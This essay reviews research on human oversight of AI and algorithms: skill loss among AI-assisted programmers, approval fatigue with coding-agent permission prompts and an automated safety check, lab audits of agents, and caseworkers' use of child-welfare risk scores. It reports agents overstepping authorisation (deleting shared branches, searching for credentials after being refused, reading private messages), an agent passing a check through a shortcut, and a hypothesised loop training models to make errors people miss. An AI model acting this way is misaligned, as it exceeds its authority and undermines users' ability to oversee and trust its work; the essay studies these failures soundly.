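Others weren't worried. One engineer admitted losing skills but said they could come back if necessary, adding, "I just don't need them anymore!" Another had lost only less important abilities, such as making charts, and could still write critical code well. A third thought worrying about getting rusty made sense only if coding returned to how it was before AI, which this engineer did not expect.

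These interviews can't show how common each view is. Anthropic advertised the survey on internal message channels, which brought 68 responses. It also wrote directly to 207 people on 20 teams, of whom 64 responded. It then interviewed the first 53 who replied. People with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to answer, and respondents gave their names to their employer, which sells Claude. The survey dates from August 2025, when the models were weaker.

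A later survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without* (2026), asked developers to compare working with and without AI. With AI, they felt less in control of the design and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. Their ratings for finding and fixing bugs were practically unchanged, but they reported much less use of a debugger to step through code line by line. They may therefore be fixing as many bugs while learning less from each.

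The paradox is sharper for newcomers. In *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil, who decided whether to use AI mainly by whether they could check the result. One said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do". This rule is sensible but works only for people who have already learned to do things without AI. Bastos and Ribeiro argue that AI encourages shallow learning just as employers start to demand the judgement that comes from deeper learning. Their evidence is self-reported, and they found many of the participants through personal contacts.

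### Replacing practice or supporting it

If AI harms learning mainly by doing the work that people would have learned from, people who keep doing that work should still learn. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) studied this using logic puzzles in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. Their 124 participants used clues to put six objects in order. They solved some puzzles alone, then worked for 20 minutes in one of three randomly assigned conditions, then solved more puzzles alone. One condition had no AI. In the other two, participants could ask a simulated AI for the correct position of one object, losing a small number of points in one condition and a larger number in the other.

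All three groups improved on average. The number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 with expensive AI and 1.32 with cheap AI. This order is consistent with easy help reducing learning, but the evidence is weak because the difference between cheap AI and no AI was significant only by a lenient test (one-sided, p < 0.10). In the final round the three groups were about equally accurate, but the cheap-AI group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that had never had AI.

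Wu and colleagues also measured the share of their time people spent thinking before they asked for help. People who spent a larger share improved more, while the number of requests made no difference after adjusting for that share and initial ability. But participants chose when to ask, so persistence or interest in the puzzles could explain both the effort and the improvement. The link was also small, and its 95% interval only just excluded zero. The simulated AI was always right, so participants had no errors to catch.

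Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao separates AI that replaces a learner's practice from AI that supports it by explaining, hinting and checking. The site doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao looked for signs of it in people's practice. Someone who submits AI-written solutions should solve more problems on the first attempt, need fewer attempts overall and make fewer quick retries after a failure.

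Yao then compared ordinary users with those who had qualified for the ICPC or the IOI, two international contests that supervise finalists in person and prohibit AI. Among 5,283 ordinary users, those with stronger signs improved less after ChatGPT's release. Signs one standard deviation stronger were associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, when the average gain was about 300. Among 1,407 contest qualifiers, Yao found no clear relationship.

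At the ICPC itself, contestants who had started competing after AI coding tools arrived did slightly better if their practice had shifted further towards the pattern. Each additional standard deviation of this shift was associated with about 0.16 more problems solved, compared with a group average of 4.8. Yao's explanation is that the open site contains both kinds of AI user, while the contests' qualifying rounds remove people who let AI practise for them.

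This is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it. Practice habits did not change abruptly when ChatGPT came out, so the pattern may partly reflect something other than AI. The ICPC result rests on 67 contestants from the AI era, whose scores belong to teams of three. Yao also used different measures for the two results, comparing how strongly ordinary users showed the pattern but how far each ICPC contestant had moved towards it. When he applied the second measure to ordinary users, the relationship disappeared. The difference between ordinary users and qualifiers is only just significant (p = 0.048), and it depends partly on which qualifiers remained active on the site.

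Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Bastani and colleagues chose the kind of help given to about a thousand high-school mathematics students, as described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026). An ordinary GPT-4 tutor raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores in a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss in the exam.

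Fan also describes a trial with 211 people in which access to AI raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. So AI assistance does not always make people learn less. The design of the tool matters, and a company could give its junior developers one that gives explanations and hints. They would probably deliver less code at first, and the studies don't show how long the benefit would take to appear.

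### The accountants who lost their software

An engineer who says old skills could come back is making a prediction about people who once had them. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) examines a case where workers had to recover such skills. For over a decade, a Finnish IT company had used specialised, non-AI software to calculate how fixed assets lose value and to fill in the tax forms. In 2015 the company replaced it with a general accounting system that left much of this work to its accountants.

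One accountant had known how to do the calculations by hand but had forgotten parts of the process. Another had started this work after the software arrived and had never learned to do them by hand. Neither had noticed a problem while the software was running. They had good reason to trust it because the tax office and the auditors never complained about its reports.

The accountants could not tell the company everything the new system needed to do, because the old one had carried out some steps without their knowledge. For two years nobody made one of the required allocations, and the accountants discovered this only when the balance sheet figures didn't match. Reduced effort might explain why the Polish doctors found fewer adenomas, but more effort would not have led the accountants to check a step they didn't know existed.

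The accountants did recover, by studying the regulations, taking courses, writing manuals and copying the old software's forms into spreadsheets. They could compare new calculations with the software's past results, and the company paid its maker for help with the hardest cases. This partly supports the engineer's optimism, but the accountants had correct old records to learn from and outside experts who still understood the process.

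The evidence comes from interviews, and only three interviewees had worked with both systems. Nobody tested their skills before or after. Still, it is a useful warning against relying on developers to say whether they have lost anything important, because the accountants would probably have said no. Rinta-Kahila expects the second accountant's problem to spread. In *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), he says that future programmers without hands-on experience may not understand the foundations of coding well.

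### Whether AI is the next compiler

The best reply to all this is that programmers have given up skills before and been better off. Early programmers wrote instructions for a particular machine and managed its memory themselves. Programmers today write in languages such as Python, and other software translates their code. Hardly any developers read the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their programs, and nobody accuses them of failing to oversee the compiler. Some Anthropic engineers see plain English as the next such language, and would rather think about what the product should do for its users than about individual lines of code.

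One of them pointed out that the earlier change also had a downside, since most engineers no longer deeply understand how memory works. This hardly matters for most of them because of the kind of errors compilers make, so the comparison with AI holds only if AI makes similar errors.

For a developer to rely on AI-written code without reading it, the AI's errors would have to be so rare that when a program misbehaved, she could nearly always assume her own instructions were to blame. Any remaining errors would have to show up as error messages or failed tests, so that she could find them without reading the code. They would also have to be repeatable. A compiler that mistranslates something will normally do so again under the same conditions, so an expert can find the cause and fix it for everyone. An AI may write different code each time it gets the same request, so correcting one program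 does little to prevent errors in the next.

A compiler also has an exact definition of what counts as a correct translation, but an English request leaves many details unspecified. Suppose a developer asks an AI for a web page where customers can view their invoices. The page shows the right invoice every time she tries it, and all her tests pass. But it never checks that the invoice belongs to the person requesting it, so anyone who changes the number in the web address can read another customer's invoice. To catch this, she has to read the code or know to test for it, and either way she needs to understand something about how such pages work.

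AI already comes close to meeting these conditions for some code. A chart's author can see when it looks wrong, and a script run once and thrown away can do little lasting harm. In Anthropic's interviews, engineers said they tended to delegate this sort of work, where mistakes are easy to spot or don't matter much. The comparison is much weaker for security, payments or medical software, where a fault can go unnoticed until somebody exploits it or gets hurt.

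Better models will make errors rarer, and it may become reasonable to leave more and more code unread. But a lower error rate does not by itself make the remaining errors easier to see. Similarly, Yao writes that losing routine skills looks harmless if AI is always available and reliable, but not where it still makes mistakes that take expertise to catch. A company could find out which situation it is in by reviewing the faults that reached its customers and counting how many of them its tests could have caught without anyone reading the code.

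## People who approve an AI agent's actions one by one

A developer who reads an AI's code before releasing it can stop most mistakes in time. But coding agents also run commands, delete files and send data to other computers while they work, and the developer can't always undo these actions. Many agents therefore ask for permission first.

### How an agent asks, and why the prompts pile up

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for the user's approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. It showed the command on the screen, and the user could approve it, reject it, or tell Claude Code to stop asking about commands of that kind.

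Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the accidents that approval prompts should prevent. One user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a project). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Another agent was refused access to a system and began searching the computer for other credentials. Anthropic calls such actions overeager because they serve the user's goal but go beyond what the user authorised.

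Developers get many permission prompts because one instruction leads to many actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that each instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Not all of these need permission, but a developer can still face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. One of the 18 software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

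The prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that they show a command but not its effect on the user's files. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in setup.py, which the user may never have opened. However attentive she is, that line doesn't give her epistemic access to what the command will do.

### Anthropic's figures

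According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company had earlier reported 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. A quarter of interactive sessions now start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. To test this, it hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study, and they worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

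The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 (89%). It uses a second AI model to decide whether to block each action, based on the user's messages and the action the agent proposes. The second model doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout.

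Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the check let through. Testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands the check missed, where a second reviewer would have been most useful, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. Having these testers review what the check let through would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

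### What a vendor's test can show

This is strong evidence that a permission prompt is poor protection when the person answering it has little at stake. The sample was large, the vendor recorded what people did instead of asking them, and everyone saw a command that should have been easy to recognise as dangerous. The testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which, if anything, probably made them more careful.

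It is weaker evidence about developers at work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and no colleague would have had to restore a database if they approved its deletion. It is also unclear how much they knew about programming. Anthropic's article calls them "paid professional testers", while a chart caption that the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog calls them "paid developers". Developers who know a project would presumably do better, but they would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the automated check.

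The 17% and 5% figures come from different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when each tester would see it. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were mostly people who clicked quickly, part of the fall from 17% to 5% reflects who they were rather than how tired they had become.

Anthropic also doesn't give a false alarm rate for the testers, and it published the results in an announcement for its own product. It says data from users' real sessions are consistent with the test results. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who use auto mode may give their agents different work.

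Anthropic's earlier tests of the check were less favorable. The check missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions from its own staff's sessions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

### Why 97% says so little

Suppose an agent sends 1,000 approval prompts, 10 of them for dangerous actions. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 990, or 99%. Users who approve 97% would be rejecting more than necessary if their agents were this safe, so the 97% figure can't by itself show that they are careless.

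| Invented reviewer | Dangerous prompts stopped (of 10) | Harmless prompts rejected (of 990) | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 9 | 21 | 90% | 2.1% | 97% |
| Careless | 1 | 29 | 10% | 2.9% | 97% |

The careless reviewer may have good reasons for her 29 rejections, such as preferring a different tool or wanting to type a command herself. But she lets through nine dangerous actions, compared with her colleague's one. Anthropic's experiment is more informative than its 97% figure because the company planted the error, a swapped prompt, and so knew the right answer.

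The same difficulty affects studies of how reviewers change over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code changes that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Approvals of human-written changes in those projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.

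The reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review by the end. Yu and colleagues think this suggests habituation rather than a justified rise in trust, because a reviewer with justified trust would still inspect the code as closely. This argument is not very convincing, since a careful reviewer would also have less to comment on if the code improved. They acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly, so the rise in approvals could reflect either better code or less careful review.

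Survey answers don't settle the question either. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. About three quarters said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. If they do, they may catch many more dangerous commands than their general habits suggest. But these are self-reports, and Anthropic's testers might also have said that they check such requests more closely.

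### Whether overseeing agents degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi go beyond approval fatigue and argue that oversight degrades the overseer. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so its user starts to rely on shortcuts, such as trusting an explanation because it is fluent. She relies on these shortcuts more as she gets out of practice.

Mitchell and colleagues add that training can create a feedback loop. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. But a tired user approves whatever is easy to approve. Training on her approvals would then favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, whether or not developers intended it, and these would make the next user even less careful. In the worst case, a model would learn to make the kinds of mistakes that people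 don't notice.

The evidence supports some of these steps better than others. Anthropic's later figures fit the claim that people stop looking closely. But a catch rate that falls within one session shows a loss of attention, which a break might restore, rather than a loss of skill. In the trials where developers learned less when AI wrote their code, they were learning skills they didn't yet have. Nobody seems to have tested whether months of approving an agent's actions make an experienced developer worse at recognising a dangerous one.

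The training loop is an inference, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". They cite research in which users preferred and trusted models that flattered them, so approval could plausibly reward the wrong thing. However, nobody has followed the whole loop, from tired users to a changed model to users who catch fewer errors. A company could look for it by planting the same errors in the work of successive models and checking whether users miss more of them as the models' summaries become smoother.

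Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that agents are changing too fast for that.

Another objection is that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. They partly agree, but argue that explanations help only someone who still has the attention and skill to assess them, and that no interface can fix an excessive workload. Small experiments partly support this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) presents a display that sets out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The twelve people who tested it found errors faster, but their final judgements were hardly more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

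The last objection Mitchell and colleagues answer is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that an agent flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail. They add that training on users' preferences can't replace oversight if those users have stopped paying attention. That seems right, but Anthropic's results suggest that even if agents stay unreliable, a person doesn't have to oversee each action. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks only for properties that need no judgement. Anthropic's auto mode also judges what the user meant to allow, and it seems to do this better than most people who click through prompts.

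### Three kinds of oversight in a biology laboratory

For work that matters, it is not enough to check that a command is harmless, because a command can be safe to run and still do the wrong thing. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. Passi also co-wrote the position paper with Mitchell, so the two works are not independent.

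The clearest case comes from an audit of an agent's work after it had finished. The team asked the agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to stand in for all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it went through the agent's steps.

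Such audits take time. In another study that Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read.

Monitoring an agent live is even harder, since the user has to follow it while it works. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, showed them an easier way on a task about how flies walk. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so on a graph of their positions one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't do this, Ryo can tell at a glance that something has already gone wrong.

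But some errors don't show up in a graph like this. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that passes data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the graph will still look plausible. Ryo's team didn't watch its agents continuously, so the example illustrates what a good warning sign might look like, but doesn't show that live monitoring works.

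People can steer an agent before a run by telling it how to do the task. The team argued about how much to tell it. A minimal prompt gave only the goal, the data and the desired output, so the agent had to supply the method, and it did slightly worse. A maximal prompt set out the intermediate steps, but it cost more to run, and the project's supervisor worried that it would "smuggle a solution" into the test. Outside a test, giving the agent the solution is fine, but a scientist who has to write out every step saves little by delegating.

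All of this evidence comes from one laboratory whose job was to look for agents' failures, so it doesn't show how often agents take such shortcuts. It does show that these scientists needed to know the proper method to recognise when an agent had used a wrong one, even when the agent's answer was right.

### Fewer, larger decisions

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, where software checks routine actions and the user mainly decides what the agent should do. This fits how people already divide the work in the sessions Anthropic analyzed, where users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

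Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Users could spend the time this frees on reading plans properly, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that they engage with them. But it doesn't show that they catch more errors, because people may also reject a plan when they have changed their minds or prefer another approach. Anthropic hasn't published the share of faulty plans that users catch.

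Asking people for approval less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. For another group, software allowed 8 harmless actions and asked about the other 10, including all 7 that went too far. This group blocked 53.9% of the 7, so fewer prompts didn't help.

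A third group set rules in advance and blocked about 20 percentage points less than the people who approved every action. Each rule could allow a type of action, forbid it or have the agent ask, and the group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent then asked about an action that went too far, they approved it two times out of three. People in all three groups felt equally in control.

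Yan's simulation took about eleven minutes and had no real consequences, so it can't show what fewer prompts would do for someone at the end of a long day. Some of the excessive actions were also harmless enough that people may have welcomed them, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone let the agent do.

The main drawback of approving only plans is that the user no longer sees whether the agent followed them. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who put a lot of work into planning with their agents but rarely watched them run. When they reviewed the results, many treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. In the fruit-fly case, a plan to average each fly's speed and then average across the group would have deserved approval, but the agent would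 still have used only one fly.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic's usage data suggest that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt their agents more often. They may still be paying attention, having learned when to check the agent's work. But interrupting helps only when users notice a problem, and the data don't show how often they miss one.

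The software's mistakes suggest that users should still decide whether a risky action is one they agreed to. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Because she knows best what she meant, it would be more useful to ask her a short question about the effect, such as whether she wants to overwrite her colleagues' work, than to ask her to approve a line of code.

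For routine coding, it seems sensible to have people review plans, leave individual actions to software, and bring people back in for actions that are hard to undo or that they may not have authorised. Somebody should also compare a sample of finished work with its plan, step by step. Neither a permission prompt nor a good plan would have caught the agent that used one fly, but this comparison would have.

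Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which requires knowing the system well. Users may not learn much about it from approving plans, and they probably didn't learn much from clicking through hundreds of prompts either.

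## Child-welfare caseworkers and risk scores

The only thing the user of a coding agent knows that the software doesn't is what she meant to allow, but child-welfare caseworkers often know a good deal more than the tools they oversee. In the United States, when a teacher, nurse or neighbour reports suspected child abuse or neglect, agency staff have to decide quickly whether to investigate. An unnecessary investigation can traumatise a family, while a missed one can leave a child in danger. Some counties now give these staff a risk score for each child.

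### How the tool produces a score, and when staff may depart from it

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, describe a tool used in a large Colorado county. It estimates how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home and place them in foster care within two years. The developers trained it on about 500,000 past cases. They gave it several hundred facts about each household, leaving out race, ethnicity and disability, and fitted a logistic regression:

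log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of removal, each x is a fact such as the number of earlier reports about the family, and each b is that fact's weight. The fitting method penalises large weights, so facts that add little to the prediction get a weight of zero.

The tool then sorts children into 20 bands and shows staff a number from 1 to 20. The chance of removal is less than 0.5% for a child with a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15, and 48% for a score of 20. Slightly more than half of the children with the highest score therefore stay at home.

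Agencies use removal from the home as a proxy for serious maltreatment, which they can't observe directly. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also used to predict further reports. It stopped because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), by the county's human services department.

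The Colorado tool relies mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and doesn't use the report that staff are deciding about. So a child with no past contact may get a low score even if the caller clearly describes sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate.

Staff in that county can choose whether to consult the score, and can decide as they like. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, describes stricter rules in Allegheny, where overruling a high score takes more effort than overruling a low one. If the score is above 17 and the report involves a child of 16 or under, the default is to investigate, and a screener who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval. If the score is below 11 and every child is 12 or older, the tool recommends against investigating, but the screener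 can order an investigation without anyone's approval.

### Recorded meetings in Douglas County

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The usable recordings covered 41 team meetings and 207 reports. The county randomly chose which teams could see scores from a similar tool. Those teams reviewed the family's history and the new report, made a first assessment, and only then looked at the score.

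Caseworkers moved on when the risk score matched their team's view. Eiermann and colleagues found no case of a caseworker questioning such a score.

Caseworkers mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range. One said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." One team couldn't decide whether a complicated report justified an investigation, so they looked up the score, but it was an 8 and didn't help them decide. This is unfortunate because advice would be most useful in doubtful cases. The screen also showed the chance of removal at each score, so teams could have agreed on a level of risk that justified investigating, but they discussed only the score from 1 to 20.

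Caseworkers paid more attention to very high and very low scores. When one of these scores contradicted their own judgment, they usually explained why they thought the tool was wrong. Some said it gave too much weight to a family's past and couldn't account for a recent event such as a divorce. Others suspected that it was too sensitive to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, or that it lacked context. One team thought a score was too high because it counted allegations against a parent the child didn't stay with overnight.

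Some of these explanations were sound, since the tool did ignore the new report. Others were guesses. The caseworkers had received three hours of training, and some admitted they hadn't read the materials. Some expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, though this tool didn't use criminal records. People can also easily think of something a tool might have missed, so a caseworker's explanation is not much evidence that the caseworker is right.

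Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score. The scores were 16 and 20, and both times the team became more cautious. Across all the reports, they found no significant relationship between the score and the decision to investigate, but the estimate is imprecise. A score ten points higher could have multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 0.4 to 1.8.

All of this evidence comes from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. Eiermann and colleagues didn't follow the children, so the transcripts can't show whether the teams were right to keep their decisions.

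### Blending the score with one's own judgement

Social workers describe themselves as more open to these tools than the Douglas County transcripts suggest. Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed 13 practitioners in Britain and the United States about three tools. Nine combined the tool's output with their own judgement, five ignored it and one deferred to it. (Two people fell into two groups.)

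Snow identifies five conditions that seemed to affect whether practitioners combined the tool's predictions with their own judgement. Practitioners who combined them understood what data the tool used and what it predicted, accepted that human judgement also has limits, and thought the tool was useful. Many had been able to give feedback on it or suggest changes. They also found that it mostly confirmed what they expected, which Snow considers a poor reason to trust it. Those who ignored the tool tended to report the opposite on all five. The interviews can't establish whether these conditions led practitioners to use the tool, because someone who has already decided to ignore it has little reason to learn how it works.

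Five of the 13 were not yet using their tool, so their answers were hypothetical. Snow also counted people as blending if they were willing to reconsider a decision. One practitioner said that a score of 20 "makes me think again a little bit", though perhaps without a change of mind. A team in Douglas County could have reconsidered a decision and kept it, and the score would have appeared to have no effect.

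The one practitioner who deferred to the tool said she would investigate a child with five risk flags even if her own contact with the child had raised no concerns. That may have been caution more than trust in the tool. Nobody described dropping a concern because of a low score. So these social workers show little sign of the automation bias found in people who click through an AI agent's permission prompts. Training may be part of the reason, since some agencies teach their staff not to rely on the tool alone.

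### Knowledge the tool doesn't have

One of the practitioners who ignored the tool listed things to look for on a home visit: "Have they got food in the fridge? Is the carpet sticky?" A reviewer can check the score against such details because they don't come from the tool or its data.

Suppose a child has a score of 15, and therefore a 14% chance of removal. A nurse has reported an injury that, among children with this score, is four times as common in those who are later removed as in the rest. The report multiplies the odds of removal by four, from about 0.16 to 0.65, which raises the probability to 39%. A caseworker who knows about the injury has a good reason to treat the case as more serious than the score alone would justify. The family's ten earlier reports would not give her such a reason, because the score already takes them into account and she would be counting them twice.

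For a time, a technical fault caused Allegheny County's tool to show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues, whose study Rittenhouse and colleagues summarise, found that screeners were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. This suggests that screeners use independent knowledge to judge cases, since the difference is hard to explain otherwise. The episode is about as close as this field comes to a test with planted errors, but the lower rate of agreement does not show that screeners caught most of the wrong scores.

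Independent knowledge can still be mistaken. Snow gave practitioners a hypothetical case in which the tool rated a child as low risk and they had wrongly dismissed a very similar case the week before. Several said the earlier mistake would make them more cautious. A caseworker's impression of an untidy home may also reflect her own standards more than any danger to the child.

The home visit also often comes too late to be compared with the score. In Allegheny and in the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, the screening staff who see the score haven't visited the home about the current allegations, and the investigators who do visit don't see the score. The screening staff's main advantage over the score is the caller's account. Even that advantage would shrink if newer AI tools analysed written descriptions of the allegations, a scenario that Eiermann and colleagues suggest researchers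 should study. Some of Snow's interviewees already had tools that drew on case notes, but believed the tools couldn't use qualitative information. Unless caseworkers know exactly what goes into a score, they can't tell which of their reasons for disagreeing rest on information it leaves out.

### Responsibility without control in Wisconsin

Information that the tool lacks is of little use to a caseworker who isn't allowed to act on it. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) reports on two years of fieldwork at a non-profit agency in Wisconsin, including 80 meetings and 20 interviews. The state requires the agency to use CANS, a 104-item assessment of a foster child's needs and strengths. CANS is not a risk score for maltreatment. Its designers meant it to help people talk about a child's care, but the state also uses the answers to calculate which mental-health services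 the child should receive, which of five levels of foster home is suitable, and how much to pay the foster parents.

Four in five interviewees said they had to use the placement that CANS recommended. The calculation doesn't account for whether a suitable home has room. It is based on a child's behaviour over the past 30 days, so it can't predict the needs of a child who becomes severely ill every holiday season. When a child gets better, the foster parents receive less money, which penalizes them for doing well.

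Caseworkers got round this by exaggerating a child's needs in their answers so that a foster family would be paid enough to continue fostering, or by adjusting the scores to fit the only home available. A programme director, who didn't regard this as cheating, compared CANS to any other policy and said, "we interpret it and bend it however necessary".

Saxena and Guha write that caseworkers lose discretion to such tools but still have to take responsibility when the results are bad for families. In Tummers's terms, this looks like operational powerlessness, because the caseworkers couldn't openly choose what they thought best for a particular child. They also had reason to see the policy as meaningless for their clients, since it sent some children to therapy they didn't need. This is an interpretation, because nobody gave these caseworkers the policy alienation scale, and those who had found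 a way around the rules might not have scored very high on powerlessness.

Because of the workaround, the agency's records no longer show what the children need. The state took away caseworkers' official discretion, but they still exercise it unofficially, and this is harder for supervisors to review because the caseworkers' judgements are disguised as assessments.

Staff were much happier with 7ei, a tool the agency built itself. Teams use it to discuss and score seven areas of a child's life and to track changes over time. It doesn't prescribe a placement. But the agency also invested in training and regular meetings with experienced colleagues, so the tool's design may not be the main reason for its success. An earlier eight-month study, *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021), also concluded that algorithms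 should support caseworkers' discretion instead of replacing it. Both studies took place in the same child-welfare system, so the earlier one is not independent confirmation. Only two of Saxena and Guha's 20 interviewees were case managers, the people who deal with families directly and often quit within two years.

### Whether overruling a score helps children

Caseworkers value their discretion, but it is worth protecting for the children's sake only if it leads to better decisions. The best evidence that it might is a trial by Grimon and Mills, which randomly assigned whether staff could see a risk score for each of 4,681 children. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose scores staff could see (p = 0.068). A broader index of harm, based on six kinds of hospital visit, was also lower (p = 0.046).

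Staff achieved this without investigating more families overall or investigating children with high scores more often. That may have been right, because a high score means that removal is relatively likely, not that another investigation would help. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had already been investigated in the previous year. The teams' notes suggest that the score led them to talk more about what had changed in the family. So the flat relationship between scores and decisions in Douglas County doesn't prove that the scores were useless.

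Grimon and Mills also estimate that staff with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. This estimate is less certain than the main result, because the algorithm didn't decide any cases in the trial by itself. The evidence for the main result isn't overwhelming either, and the trial found no clear effect on further reports or removals.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports another randomised trial, covering 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors kept their discretion. When supervisors could see the score, their decisions matched it more closely. They arranged more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Some of that fall could be because children no longer lived in the homes that people had been reporting.

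Allegheny County's results are less favourable to overrides. After the county introduced its tool in 2016, the share of reports that staff declined to investigate but that were followed by a child's removal within six months fell from 1.50% to 1.17% for white children and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black children. The improvement came from high-scoring reports, where screeners usually need permission to overrule the tool. The racial gap in investigation rates also narrowed most among these reports. This suggests that restricting screeners' discretion did some good.

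However, Rittenhouse and colleagues compared periods before and after the tool arrived, not randomly chosen groups. Investigating more high-scoring families also reduces this kind of error almost automatically, because it leaves fewer of them uninvestigated. Unnecessary investigations also fell, which is more encouraging. Two of the three researchers lead the wider research programme on such tools, and one of them led the development of the Colorado tool that Grimon and Mills tested.

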